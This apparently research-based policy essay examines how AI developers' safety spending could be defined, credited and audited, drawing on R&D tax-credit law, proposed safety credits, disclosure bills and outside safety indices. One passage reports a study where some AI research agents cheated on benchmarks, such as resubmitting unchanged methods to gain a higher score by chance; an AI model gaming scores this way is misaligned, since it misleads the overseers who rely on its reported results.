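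Part of the explanation is that InnoCom firms have to apply and undergo a special audit, so the authorities can concentrate on them. Under a general credit, the same auditors have to watch every firm that does research. This is a sensible argument for certification, but the simulation doesn't measure how much American companies actually relabel. It also uses a simplified version of the US credit, in which the base amount equals what each firm would have spent anyway.

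### Looking for clusters elsewhere

The 24.2% figure shouldn't be applied to American or British claims. InnoCom offers a large reward for crossing a threshold, while an ordinary credit pays a little more for each additional dollar. Without a threshold, companies have no reason to cluster, so economists can't use the same method on the credit as a whole.

Some of the credit's detailed rules do set numerical thresholds, however, such as the 80% wage rule. In *Betz*, the adviser put two vice presidents at exactly that figure. An examiner with data from thousands of claims could check whether far more employees fall just above 80% than just below it. A cluster wouldn't prove any particular estimate wrong, but the examiner could use it to decide where to look first.

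A promise to devote 20% of computing power to safety creates a similar threshold. There are too few frontier developers for a cluster to be visible, but an outsider could still look for the other clue, a fall in some neighbouring category, such as product testing, when reported safety spending rises. Developers would have to publish both figures every year without changing the definitions.

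## Could a similar test define AI safety spending?

An examiner can use the four-part test to decide whether an AI developer's work is research, but not whether the research is about safety. A project to make a chatbot better at writing code could pass as easily as a project to stop it from deceiving its users.

Much safety work would also fail the test because it isn't research. Before releasing a new model, staff may repeat the hazard tests they ran on the previous one, and after the release they may watch for customers using the new model to write malware. Section 41 excludes routine data collection, routine quality control and research after commercial production begins, so most of this work wouldn't qualify. A monitoring team that stops an attack has probably done more for safety than a research team whose experiments all failed, but only the research team's wages would count.

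| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| For safety | Trying out new ways to detect deception | Reviewing conversations that a filter has flagged |
| For other purposes | Trying out ways to improve a model's coding | Answering customers' questions about their bills |

The four-part test distinguishes qualifying research from other work, but it doesn't identify which work is for safety. A definition of safety spending has to do that, and whoever writes it must also decide whether to count safety work that doesn't qualify as research.

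The rows are harder to separate because the same activity can belong in either one. The IRS tells its examiners to look at the activity itself and not its intended result, but that would not settle which row applies. Suppose a team measures how well a new model finds security flaws in software. The score helps managers decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, and it also helps the sales staff pitch the model to security firms. The test records would look the same either way. To establish the purpose, an examiner would need other evidence, such as a plan dated before the test that sets out what the developer will do if the score is too high.

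### A 25% credit for eight kinds of research

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began urging Republicans in Congress to put a safety credit into that year's budget package, according to Axios. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers a 25% credit for research in eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review how well it had worked.

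Some of these areas are very broad. Research on effective ways for people and AI to interact could include much of the design work on a coding assistant. The safety area covers robustness, and a developer could describe almost any attempt to make its chatbot more reliable as robustness work. The group first described the fairness area as reducing discriminatory outcomes, but Haykel later described it as methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. That might include making a chatbot as good in Portuguese as in English, which a developer would want to do anyway to win customers in Brazil.

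The governance area covers oversight frameworks and risk management, which Section 41 would probably exclude as management studies or social science. Examiners would therefore need a new test for this area.

A developer would also have to spend more on the eight areas than it did the year before, publish its findings, and keep a public policy on how it handles risks.

The policy would help establish purpose. Haykel wants it to include "if-then" statements about what the developer will do when a model becomes too dangerous. If a policy says that the developer will delay a release when the model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, the test is easier to accept as safety work.

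Publication gives outsiders something to check, and the group would allow redactions for security. A paper is good evidence that the research took place, but it doesn't show what the research cost. A developer could also publish one project as five short papers to make a small programme look larger.

The condition on rising spending is the weakest of the three. Haykel says it ensures that the credit rewards new research and doesn't subsidise existing work. But in his example the credit is 25% of all the developer's qualifying spending, not just of the increase. A developer that spent $40 million last year and $39.9 million this year would get nothing. If it then relabelled another $200,000 of its existing work as fairness research, its total would rise to $40.1 million and it would get a credit of just over $10 million, about 50 times the amount it relabelled. Chinese firms clustered at a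 threshold where the reward for crossing it was much smaller.

Congress could remove most of this temptation by giving the credit only for the increase in spending. The developer would then get $25,000 for raising its spending from $40 million to $40.1 million. Congress would also need to add a consistency rule like the research credit's, which the proposal lacks, so that the developer couldn't count its fairness research in this year's total but not last year's.

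### A credit or an exemption?

Haykel's example is also unclear about how much money the developer would get. An imaginary company called Matrix earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25% of the $40 million, which is $10 million, and describes it both as the result of a tax credit and as income exempt from tax. A $10 million credit would cut Matrix's tax by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income would cut it by $2.1 million at the 21% corporate rate.

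| US$ million | No incentive | $10 million credit | $10 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Tax at 21% | 210 | 210 | 207.9 |
| Credit | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tax due | 210 | 200 | 207.9 |
| Saving | 0 | 10 | 2.1 |

The incentive pays for 25% of the research as a credit, but only 5.25% as an exemption. The exemption is therefore worth less than the ordinary research credit, which the Congressional Research Service estimates has an effective rate of about 8%. The group called the incentive a 25% tax credit in its original memo, so it probably wants the larger benefit.

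The memo also says the safety credit should complement existing research incentives. If Congress let a developer claim both credits for the same wages, an extra dollar of wages could earn 25 cents from the safety credit and 14 cents from the research credit, so tax advisers would look first for work they could relabel as safety.

### A credit modelled on orphan drugs

The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make a more ambitious proposal in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that for every dollar AI developers spend on safety, they spend tens or even hundreds on making their systems more capable. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

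*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) models its safety credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel points out that large drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks a safety credit could similarly affect which team a research director gives the next group of engineers or chips.

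This is a good answer to the objection that AI developers are too rich to need a subsidy. The comparison is less helpful for defining safety, because an official can count patients to find out whether a disease is rare but has no similar way to find out whether an experiment is for safety.

Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed a 2025 draft of the article and listed what would count as safety spending, including alignment research, tests of whether a system can withstand attacks, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and training staff in secure design. The professors accepted that nobody can yet measure safety investment precisely. They wanted to start with "broad but verifiable categories" and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measurements would favour developers that spend only on capabilities.

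Congress also started with a broad definition for the research credit, and had to narrow it after five years. Five years is a long time in AI, and by the time Congress narrowed a safety credit, developers would have built their budgets around the broad version and would have good reason to defend it. Some of the categories are also easier to verify than to justify. For example, an invoice can prove that 200 engineers attended a course on secure design, but not that they learned anything from it.

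Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from general capability work the most serious objection to the credit, and says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit mechanisms to deal with it. According to an online summary of Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the draft would have the IRS draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed documents and use the industry's own benchmarks. The documents would help if staff wrote them during the work. Benchmarks are a doubtful check because, as Arbel notes, scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. A developer that had done no safety research might still show an improvement.

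He also doubts that developers would go to much trouble to abuse the credit. He argues that they already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies, especially when a scandal could damage their reputations. He is probably right about diversion, since a company that can raise billions for its next model doesn't need to take money from its safety budget.

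But a developer can relabel spending without changing its work. Reporting $10 million of its reliability work as safety research would be worth $2.5 million at a 25% rate. Its reputation would suffer only if outsiders noticed, and even then it could plausibly argue that a reliable system is a safer one.

The draft would take benefits back from a developer whose systems caused a significant safety failure, which would give developers a reason to care whether their safety work succeeds. The research credit has no equivalent, because a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one. The rule wouldn't recover the benefits claimed on the relabelled $10 million unless the developer also had such a failure.

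### Five projects, three definitions

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion in a year, including $1.36 billion on the five projects below, and says that all five contribute to safety.

| Project | Cost | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $40 million | Experiments on detecting deception from a model's internal calculations |
| Training for helpfulness and refusals | $200 million | $60 million went on teaching the model when to refuse a request |
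| Hazard tests before release | $30 million | $10 million to develop new tests and $20 million to run established ones |
| Misuse filter | $90 million | $15 million to design a better filter and $75 million to run the existing one |
| Frontier training run | $1,000 million | $12 million of extra cost to try out a safety technique during the run |

A narrow definition of AI safety spending adapts the tax rules. It counts only research, and at least 80% of the research on a project must consist of experiments for safety. If a project doesn't meet that threshold, the developer can apply the test to a smaller part of it. The developer can't count costs it would have had anyway to make its product, the principle the courts applied to Union Carbide's raw materials.

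The interpretability project passes as a whole. The $200 million training project doesn't, because only $51 million of it, or about 26%, paid for safety experiments. All $51 million falls within the $60 million part on refusals, where it makes up 85%, so that part passes. The developer can count the full $60 million, including $9 million spent on stopping the model from refusing harmless requests, which is useful to customers but has little to do with safety. The developer can also count the development work on the tests ($10 million) and the filter ($15 million).

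The frontier training run may well be research under the four-part test, but nearly all of it was for building a more capable model. The developer can count only the extra $12 million as safety spending. It would have trained the model anyway to sell it, so the rest of the run doesn't count, even though the whole run supports its safety researchers, who need an advanced model to study.

A middle definition keeps these rules but also counts safety work that isn't research, so it adds the cost of running the tests and the filter. A broad definition counts the full cost of any project that has a safety purpose.

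| US$ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training for helpfulness and refusals | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Hazard tests | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Misuse filter | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Frontier training run | 12 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Total | 137 | 232 | 1,360 |
| Share of all spending | 6.9% | 11.6% | 68% |
| Value of a 25% credit | 34 | 58 | 340 |

If this developer had promised to spend a fifth of its budget on safety, it would have broken the promise under the first two definitions and spent more than three times the promised amount under the third, even though its staff did the same work in each case. Most of the difference comes from the training run, so a rule for shared costs matters more than any list of research areas.

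Small judgements can still change the narrow total a lot. Suppose an examiner decides that another $3.6 million of the work on refusals was meant to make the model more helpful. The safety share of that part falls from 85% to 79%, and the developer can no longer count any of the $60 million unless a smaller part passes, so its total drops from $137 million to $77 million. The examiner and the developer could argue about that $3.6 million for a long time, because an engineer who teaches a model to refuse questions about making explosives while still helping with chemistry homework is working on safety and helpfulness at once.

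Under the narrow definition, once the developer has finished its new hazard tests, running them becomes routine and no longer counts. If it develops no more tests and makes no more changes to its filter the following year, its narrow total falls by $25 million, even though it still tests every model and screens every conversation. A developer that wanted a high figure would have a reason to keep inventing tests when it might do better to run its existing ones more carefully.

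The middle definition is the most useful of the three for a public statement about safety spending, provided that the developer reports the $137 million of research separately from the $95 million of routine work. Readers interested in progress on unsolved problems could then look at the research figure, and those worried about the model now on sale could look at the figure for routine work.

Safety spending should include some costs that the developer would have had anyway. Business customers might refuse to buy a model without a misuse filter, so the developer might run the filter for purely commercial reasons. That is a good reason not to subsidise it, but the filter still costs $90 million and blocks dangerous requests. A government designing a tax credit needs to know what the developer would have done without the money, whereas someone checking a public statement only needs to separate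 the cost of safety work from the cost of the product.

The tax rules on which costs count would also cause problems. If $90 million of the $137 million paid for computing on chips the developer owned, Section 41 would generally allow only the remaining $47 million. The rules for rented computers aren't much help either. The Tax Adviser points out that the IRS's audit guide for the research credit, updated in June 2025, only repeats the statute's wording on computer rental. A definition of safety spending could borrow the tax rules for dividing up projects, but it would need its own rules for computing.

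### Counting publications

Outsiders can see a developer's publications but not its project costs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publications to estimate the share of research devoted to safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from an index kept by Google DeepMind. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016, while the DeepMind index began only in 2023.

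The author had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its probability of being about safety was above one half. The author then fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share had changed. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's had clearly declined, although the company has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

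The author cautioned that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, since its product teams might have started to publish more. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a year, and DeepMind's index of papers isn't really comparable with the other companies' blogs.

There are other reasons to doubt publication counts. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate website, so a count from its main blog misses that work. Developers also tend not to publish the methods that make their best models more capable. If a developer finishes ten safety projects and ten capability projects, but publishes all the safety projects and only two of the capability projects, safety makes up 83% of its publications but only half of its projects.

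A classifier that reads only paper titles has even less information than an examiner who reads only a company's project descriptions. In the five-project example, the interpretability team might publish a dozen papers in a year, while the staff who run the misuse filter publish nothing, even though their project costs almost twice as much. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used an older and slower method, a literature review that sorted companies' research by category. This shows more accurately which problems the companies work on, but it can't show how much they spend on each.

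### When AI systems do the research

Tax examiners pay close attention to staff time. An outsider might similarly measure safety spending by the share of a developer's researchers who work on safety or the hours they put in. These figures become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set groups of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score on several safety benchmarks. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

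For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising their own methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each score while the humans had to submit ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played some part.

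An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, about as much as six and a half hours of one researcher's time. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used to train the small models, which human researchers would also need. A developer that handed such work to agents could do far more safety research while recording fewer hours of it on timesheets and spending less on safety wages.

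Agent hours aren't a reliable substitute for staff hours, because an hour of cheating uses as much computing as an hour of research. The researchers caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

The share of staff who work on safety could also rise because a developer cuts other staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety. AI agents take over much of the work on capabilities, and the developer cuts its other researchers from 950 to 450. The safety team's share doubles from 5% to 10%, though the team hasn't grown and may be doing nothing new. This could well happen, because safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests. AI systems are easiest to use where success can be measured,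 and it is hard to measure whether a model has become safer or has only learned to hide its faults.

Human time still matters for now. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that agents get the best results when they work with people, who remain especially important for coming up with ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, by contrast, found that their agents did no better when they started from a human idea. This may be because their agents were trying to raise scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen, while *Aligning Autoresearch* looked at the creation of new benchmarks. A few hours spent deciding what to measure may be worth more than thousands of agent hours spent improving the score, but they would look trivial on a timesheet. People's share of the work may also keep shrinking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI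 helps to make the next one safe, and people hand over more of the research each time.

Wanchoo and Humphries (2026), who advise companies at KPMG, write in *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* that there is no guidance or case law yet on research credit claims for software that AI helped to write. They think an engineer who tests several AI-generated designs can still be carrying out a process of experimentation. They recommend that companies record which designs they rejected and why.

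They also suggest treating software bugs as failed experiments. A company could change the title of a report from "Bug: Page crashes" to "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock" and describe the hypothesis that the crash disproved. This is fair if the engineer went on to compare possible solutions, but it is only relabelling if she just fixed the page. A safety credit would invite the same relabelling, since a developer could classify fixing the crash as robustness work.

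Computing is the obvious alternative if staff time is a poor measure. Chan and colleagues think companies already track it closely to manage costs, and that software could sort the jobs on a company's chips by type. They propose that developers report how much computing each stage of work uses, such as training, evaluation, experiments and the company's own use of AI agents. They also suggest reporting computing's share of all research spending, and note that standard tax definitions of research could make companies easier to compare.

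Those definitions would help establish the total, but not how much of it went to safety, because safety work can fall under any of the stages. To report safety computing, a developer would have to label each job by purpose as well as type, preferably before running it.

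## What would an auditor of safety spending lack that a tax examiner has?

Even if a developer labelled every computing job by purpose, an outsider would need to see the labels and test them. Suppose a developer says it spent $400 million on safety and hires an accounting firm to check the figure. The firm asks for the records behind $90 million of it, and the developer refuses. The firm can decline to confirm the figure, but it can't make the developer open its files. An IRS examiner who was refused records for $90 million of claimed research spending could disallow that amount and leave the company to prove her wrong in court.

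An auditor of safety spending would need substitutes for six things that help a tax examiner. One possible source of these substitutes is an attestation engagement, in which an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, concludes in writing whether a company's claim meets stated criteria. The table compares it with a contract, a regulator and a new statute.

| What the tax examiner has | Contract with the developer | Attestation engagement | Regulator | New statute |
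|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition in law | The parties can write their own | The developer usually proposes one | Only if a statute lets it make rules | Yes |
| A claimant who must prove the claim | Yes, if the contract says so | In effect, because the practitioner needs evidence before signing | Depends on the statute | Yes |
| Compulsory access to records and witnesses | Only what the developer agrees to | No | Yes, within its powers of investigation | Yes |
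| Penalties | Damages or a lost payment | Only an unfavourable report | Some | Yes |
| Technical staff | Yes | Yes | If it can afford them | Can provide the money |
| Court rulings that accumulate | Few, especially if disputes go to private arbitration | No | Some, if companies challenge its decisions | Yes, but slowly |

### Definitions and proof

A contract can define safety spending in as much detail as Section 41 defines research, but it binds only the companies that sign it. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner should reject criteria too vague to measure against, but a precise definition can still be far too generous. Under the broad definition in the five-project example, a practitioner might correctly confirm that the developer had spent 68% of its budget on safety.

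In a tax dispute, poor records hurt the company, as they did in *George*. Critics of a developer's published safety figure have to show that it is wrong, so the developer's poor records make their case harder. An attestation engagement shifts some of the burden back to the developer, but a developer with poor records can choose not to commission one.

### Access to records

The IRS can use a summons to get information from other companies as well as the one that claimed the credit. For an AI developer, those companies could include the cloud provider that rents it chips, whose bills would be good evidence of how much computing the developer used. A private auditor would need the developer's consent to get the same bills. The developer could tell the provider to send them directly to the auditor, much as auditors ask a company's bank to confirm its balance.

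A bill in Congress would force developers to give auditors this kind of access, though for a different purpose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent third party each year to check whether it had followed it. The auditor would be entitled to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary. But the developer could stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which would make it hard for anyone else to retrace a calculation.

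If a developer included a promise of computing power in its published plan, the auditor would have to check it. The developer would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of significantly changing the plan. A rule like this might have made OpenAI explain why it later described its 2023 promise differently. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the research organisation's work on how outsiders could carry out such reviews. But the bill doesn't require the plan to include any spending promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to leave it out.

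### Penalties

The usual 20% penalty on a company's unpaid tax rises to 75% if the IRS proves fraud, and an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. An accountant auditing an AI developer's safety spending can't impose anything similar.

A customer with enough bargaining power, such as a US government agency buying AI services, could make a certain level of safety spending a condition of payment. If the developer knowingly gave a false figure and the condition mattered to the agency's decision to pay, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. Whistleblowers can also bring these cases and keep part of the money recovered, so an engineer who knew the figure was false would have a financial reason to come forward.

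The FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that a developer broke its transparency and audit rules. But its ban on knowingly false statements covers only what developers say about required subjects in the reports they must publish when they release models. Spending isn't a required subject, so the ban wouldn't apply to a false safety budget in a press release.

### Technical staff and accumulated rulings

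An independent auditor might find it easier to hire people who understand AI research than the IRS, which has lost many of its engineers. But few people have that expertise, and AI developers want to hire them too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California should carry out its AI safety law. One person who wrote or advised on that report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. An auditor who might apply for a job at a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it.

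The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives includes rules to protect auditors' independence. The annual auditor and the developer couldn't own a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result, unlike the contingency fees some tax advisers charge. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess their management of catastrophic risk at least every six months. But the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, whereas a company claiming the research credit can't choose its IRS examiner.

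Courts have refined the research credit because both sides have money at stake. The Treasury loses revenue when a claim is too high, and the company loses its credit when the IRS refuses it, so one of them often has a reason to sue. A false safety figure doesn't take a definite sum from anyone, so there may never be enough cases to produce a body of law. Auditors could partly fill that gap by publishing their decisions on difficult questions, such as how to divide the cost of training that serves both safety and helpfulness. Other auditors wouldn't have to follow those decisions, but a developer that wanted different treatment would have to explain why.

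### Why existing tax audits don't answer the question

AI developers that claim the research credit already give the IRS some of the information a safety auditor would want. Outsiders can't see it, because Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential. An IRS employee who deliberately discloses a return without authority commits a crime. This secrecy may make companies more willing to show an examiner their unpublished research, since competitors won't see it.

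A developer can publish its own return or allow the IRS to share it, but this would reveal little about safety. Section G of the tax form will list a company's largest projects, but the company can identify each one by a code. Suppose the $40 million interpretability project in the earlier example included $15 million in wages and $25 million of computing on the developer's own chips. The form might show "Project 14" with expenses of $15 million. It would omit the $25 million of computing, and no other entry would show the routine cost of the hazard tests or the misuse filter.

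The examiner also has no reason to find out whether Project 14 is about safety, since the credit is the same either way. If the IRS accepted the entire claim, the developer could truthfully say that its research had passed a tax audit, but not that the IRS had confirmed its safety spending.

### Why a developer might exaggerate

Suppose a company knowingly adds $10 million of ordinary work to its research claim, which raises its credit by $1.4 million at the 14% rate. If the IRS catches this and charges the 20% penalty, the company repays the $1.4 million and owes another $280,000. Leaving aside interest, legal costs and the effect on later years, the company would gain money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 83%. With the 75% fraud penalty, that threshold falls to 57%. The IRS can work out what each kind of overclaim is worth and concentrate on the largest.

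A safety auditor can't calculate how much a developer would gain by overstating its spending. Under the middle definition, the developer with a $2 billion budget spent $232 million on safety, or 11.6%. To report 20%, it would have to relabel another $168 million as safety spending. Successfully adding that amount to its research credit claim would raise the credit by about $23.5 million. Reporting it as safety spending would bring in no money directly, but it might help the developer recruit researchers or persuade lawmakers that they don't need to regulate it. Avoiding a strict law could be worth billions, but the higher figure might also make no difference.

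An auditor can look at timing instead. A figure that a developer publishes a week before a vote on an AI bill deserves more suspicion than one it publishes every January. Developers may also want to appear to spend little on safety when they address investors who would rather they spent the money on better products. If the safety budget in a developer's investor presentation is much smaller than the one in its public statements, the auditor should ask which definition each uses.

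### Is a false figure already illegal?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It also expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which is the closest existing equivalent to the research credit's rule on records. If a developer told parents that it spent a fifth of its budget on protecting children without ever having added up the cost, the FTC would have a plausible case. A case against a blog post about research on future superintelligence would be harder to make, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. For a first offence, the FTC often just orders a company to stop, and larger penalties usually follow only if the company breaks the order.

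US securities law also bans false statements about material facts in connection with the sale of shares, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. To win damages for fraud, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Moving $168 million from one category to another doesn't change the developer's profit, so many investors might not care. They would have more reason to care if weak safety work could lead to lawsuits or delay the next model.

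A promise of future spending is harder to challenge than a figure for past spending. If a company sincerely plans to spend the money and later changes its mind, its original statement generally wasn't fraudulent. Someone suing OpenAI for fraud over its July 2023 promise would therefore need evidence of what its managers intended at the time, as well as figures for the computing power the company delivered.

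California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, may offer the most direct way to penalize false claims about safety spending. It bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Overstating a budget for preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism could well break this rule. The case would be weaker for an inflated total that also covered bias and privacy, since much of that money is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

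Federal legislation could remove this protection. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Unless Congress included an equally broad ban on false statements, developers might face stricter controls on their models but less risk of punishment for exaggerating their safety budgets.

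### Does any law require disclosure?

No US law in force in late 2026 appears to require an AI developer to disclose how much it spends on safety. As Ziosi explains, SB 53 lets developers design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which the government can verify. A developer could comply with SB 53 by describing its tests and safeguards without saying what they cost. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

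The European Union comes a little closer with its voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power. But the code doesn't set an amount or require developers to publish one.

Several bills in the US Congress deal with related figures:

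- The FRONTIER Act would apply its plan and audit rules to developers that had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of "AI-related development expenditures" over three years. The definition of those expenditures includes security and evaluation, but puts them in the same total as training.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers disclose the computing power they use to train and run their models, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) adds that they would have to publish safety test results, and that the bill covers models with more than 10 million monthly users.
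- The AUDIT AI Act would make public companies reveal more about their AI spending and how they finance it. The bill's main targets are joint ventures and hidden debt, as Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, explains.
- A transparency bill from four senators would have the FTC enforce new disclosure rules, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. One of the four is Brian Schatz, whose office published the 2024 letter asking OpenAI about its 20% commitment.

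The first bill would be fairly easy to adapt. Developers near the threshold would already have to add up their total spending, so Congress could ask them to report safety spending separately. Congress would also have to define safety spending and decide whether to publish the figures.

None of this is likely to happen quickly. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

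### How outsiders assess developers now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn without legal powers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence on nine companies for its July edition, and seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. None of the indicators measures how much a company spends on its own safety work.

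The evidence came mainly from published documents, news reports and benchmark results. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI had answered before but didn't this time. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

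One of the institute's questions resembles what a tax examiner might ask about wages. It asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, with each person counted only once, and asked them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai answered "10+" for a team working on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. An IRS examiner who got an answer like that could disallow the wages, but the institute could only publish it.

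When the institute asked OpenAI about its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, the company said that its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. OpenAI didn't say how the money would be divided between medicine and AI, so a reader can't tell how much will go to safety. Outsiders could eventually check the grants against the recipients' accounts.

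The grades also give some idea of how much a company's reputation suffers when it abandons a promise. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The reviewers criticised them for it, yet they still took the top four places, though they may deserve those places for other reasons. If a developer can drop a pledge to pause and still outrank its competitors, it probably has little to fear from quietly missing a spending target.

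The institute that grades the companies has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open models. An auditor checking only a sum of money would face less of this kind of disagreement, at least after both sides had agreed on a definition of safety spending.

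Other outside assessors lack the same information. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that AI developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclosed about computing. If a developer doesn't disclose its total computing, an outsider can't work out what share went to safety, even with a reliable figure for the safety team's use.

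### What favours the safety auditor

The safety auditor would have far fewer companies to check. Britain's tax authority receives tens of thousands of research claims a year, while the institute's index covers nine developers. An auditor could therefore examine every developer every year, rather than only a sample or those that look suspicious. A ten-person team costing $5 million a year would add only 0.25% to the costs of a developer with a $2 billion budget.

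The auditor and the developer could also agree on the rules before the year begins. Roberson and colleagues note that US regulations already let a company and the IRS agree on which records will support a research claim. A safety auditor could go further and agree with the developer on what counts as safety spending, including how to treat shared training runs. If the definition worked badly, they could change it the following year without waiting for Congress. But if nine developers each negotiated their own definition, readers couldn't compare their figures.

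An auditor of safety spending would have some better evidence than a tax examiner. A developer's computers can automatically record every job, including its start time and the number of chips it used, whereas the shipyard in *Little Sandy Coal* estimated staff time afterwards. An auditor who arrives before the year starts can also check whether each job's purpose was labeled correctly while the engineers still remember what they were doing.

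### Is spending worth checking?

Critics of such audits could object that spending is a poor measure of safety. One developer could spend $100 million on research that leads nowhere, while another could fix a dangerous fault in an afternoon. A developer that finds a cheaper way to screen conversations would report lower safety spending without being less safe. If governments or the public rewarded high spending, developers would have a reason to choose expensive projects over more effective ones.

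This objection is strong against ranking developers by their safety budgets or setting them all the same target, but much weaker against checking a promise a developer has already made. If an employer promises to pay 5% of wages into a pension fund, its staff can check the payments even if the fund's investments do badly. OpenAI likewise promised computing power, not a solution to alignment. Researchers deciding whether to join its new team could reasonably have relied on that promise, and they needed to know whether OpenAI would keep it.

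The amount of computing a safety team received can also help explain a poor result. If the team got everything it was promised and produced nothing, the problem may be its ideas or the difficulty of the research. If it got only a tenth, the developer hasn't yet given the team's ideas a fair test.
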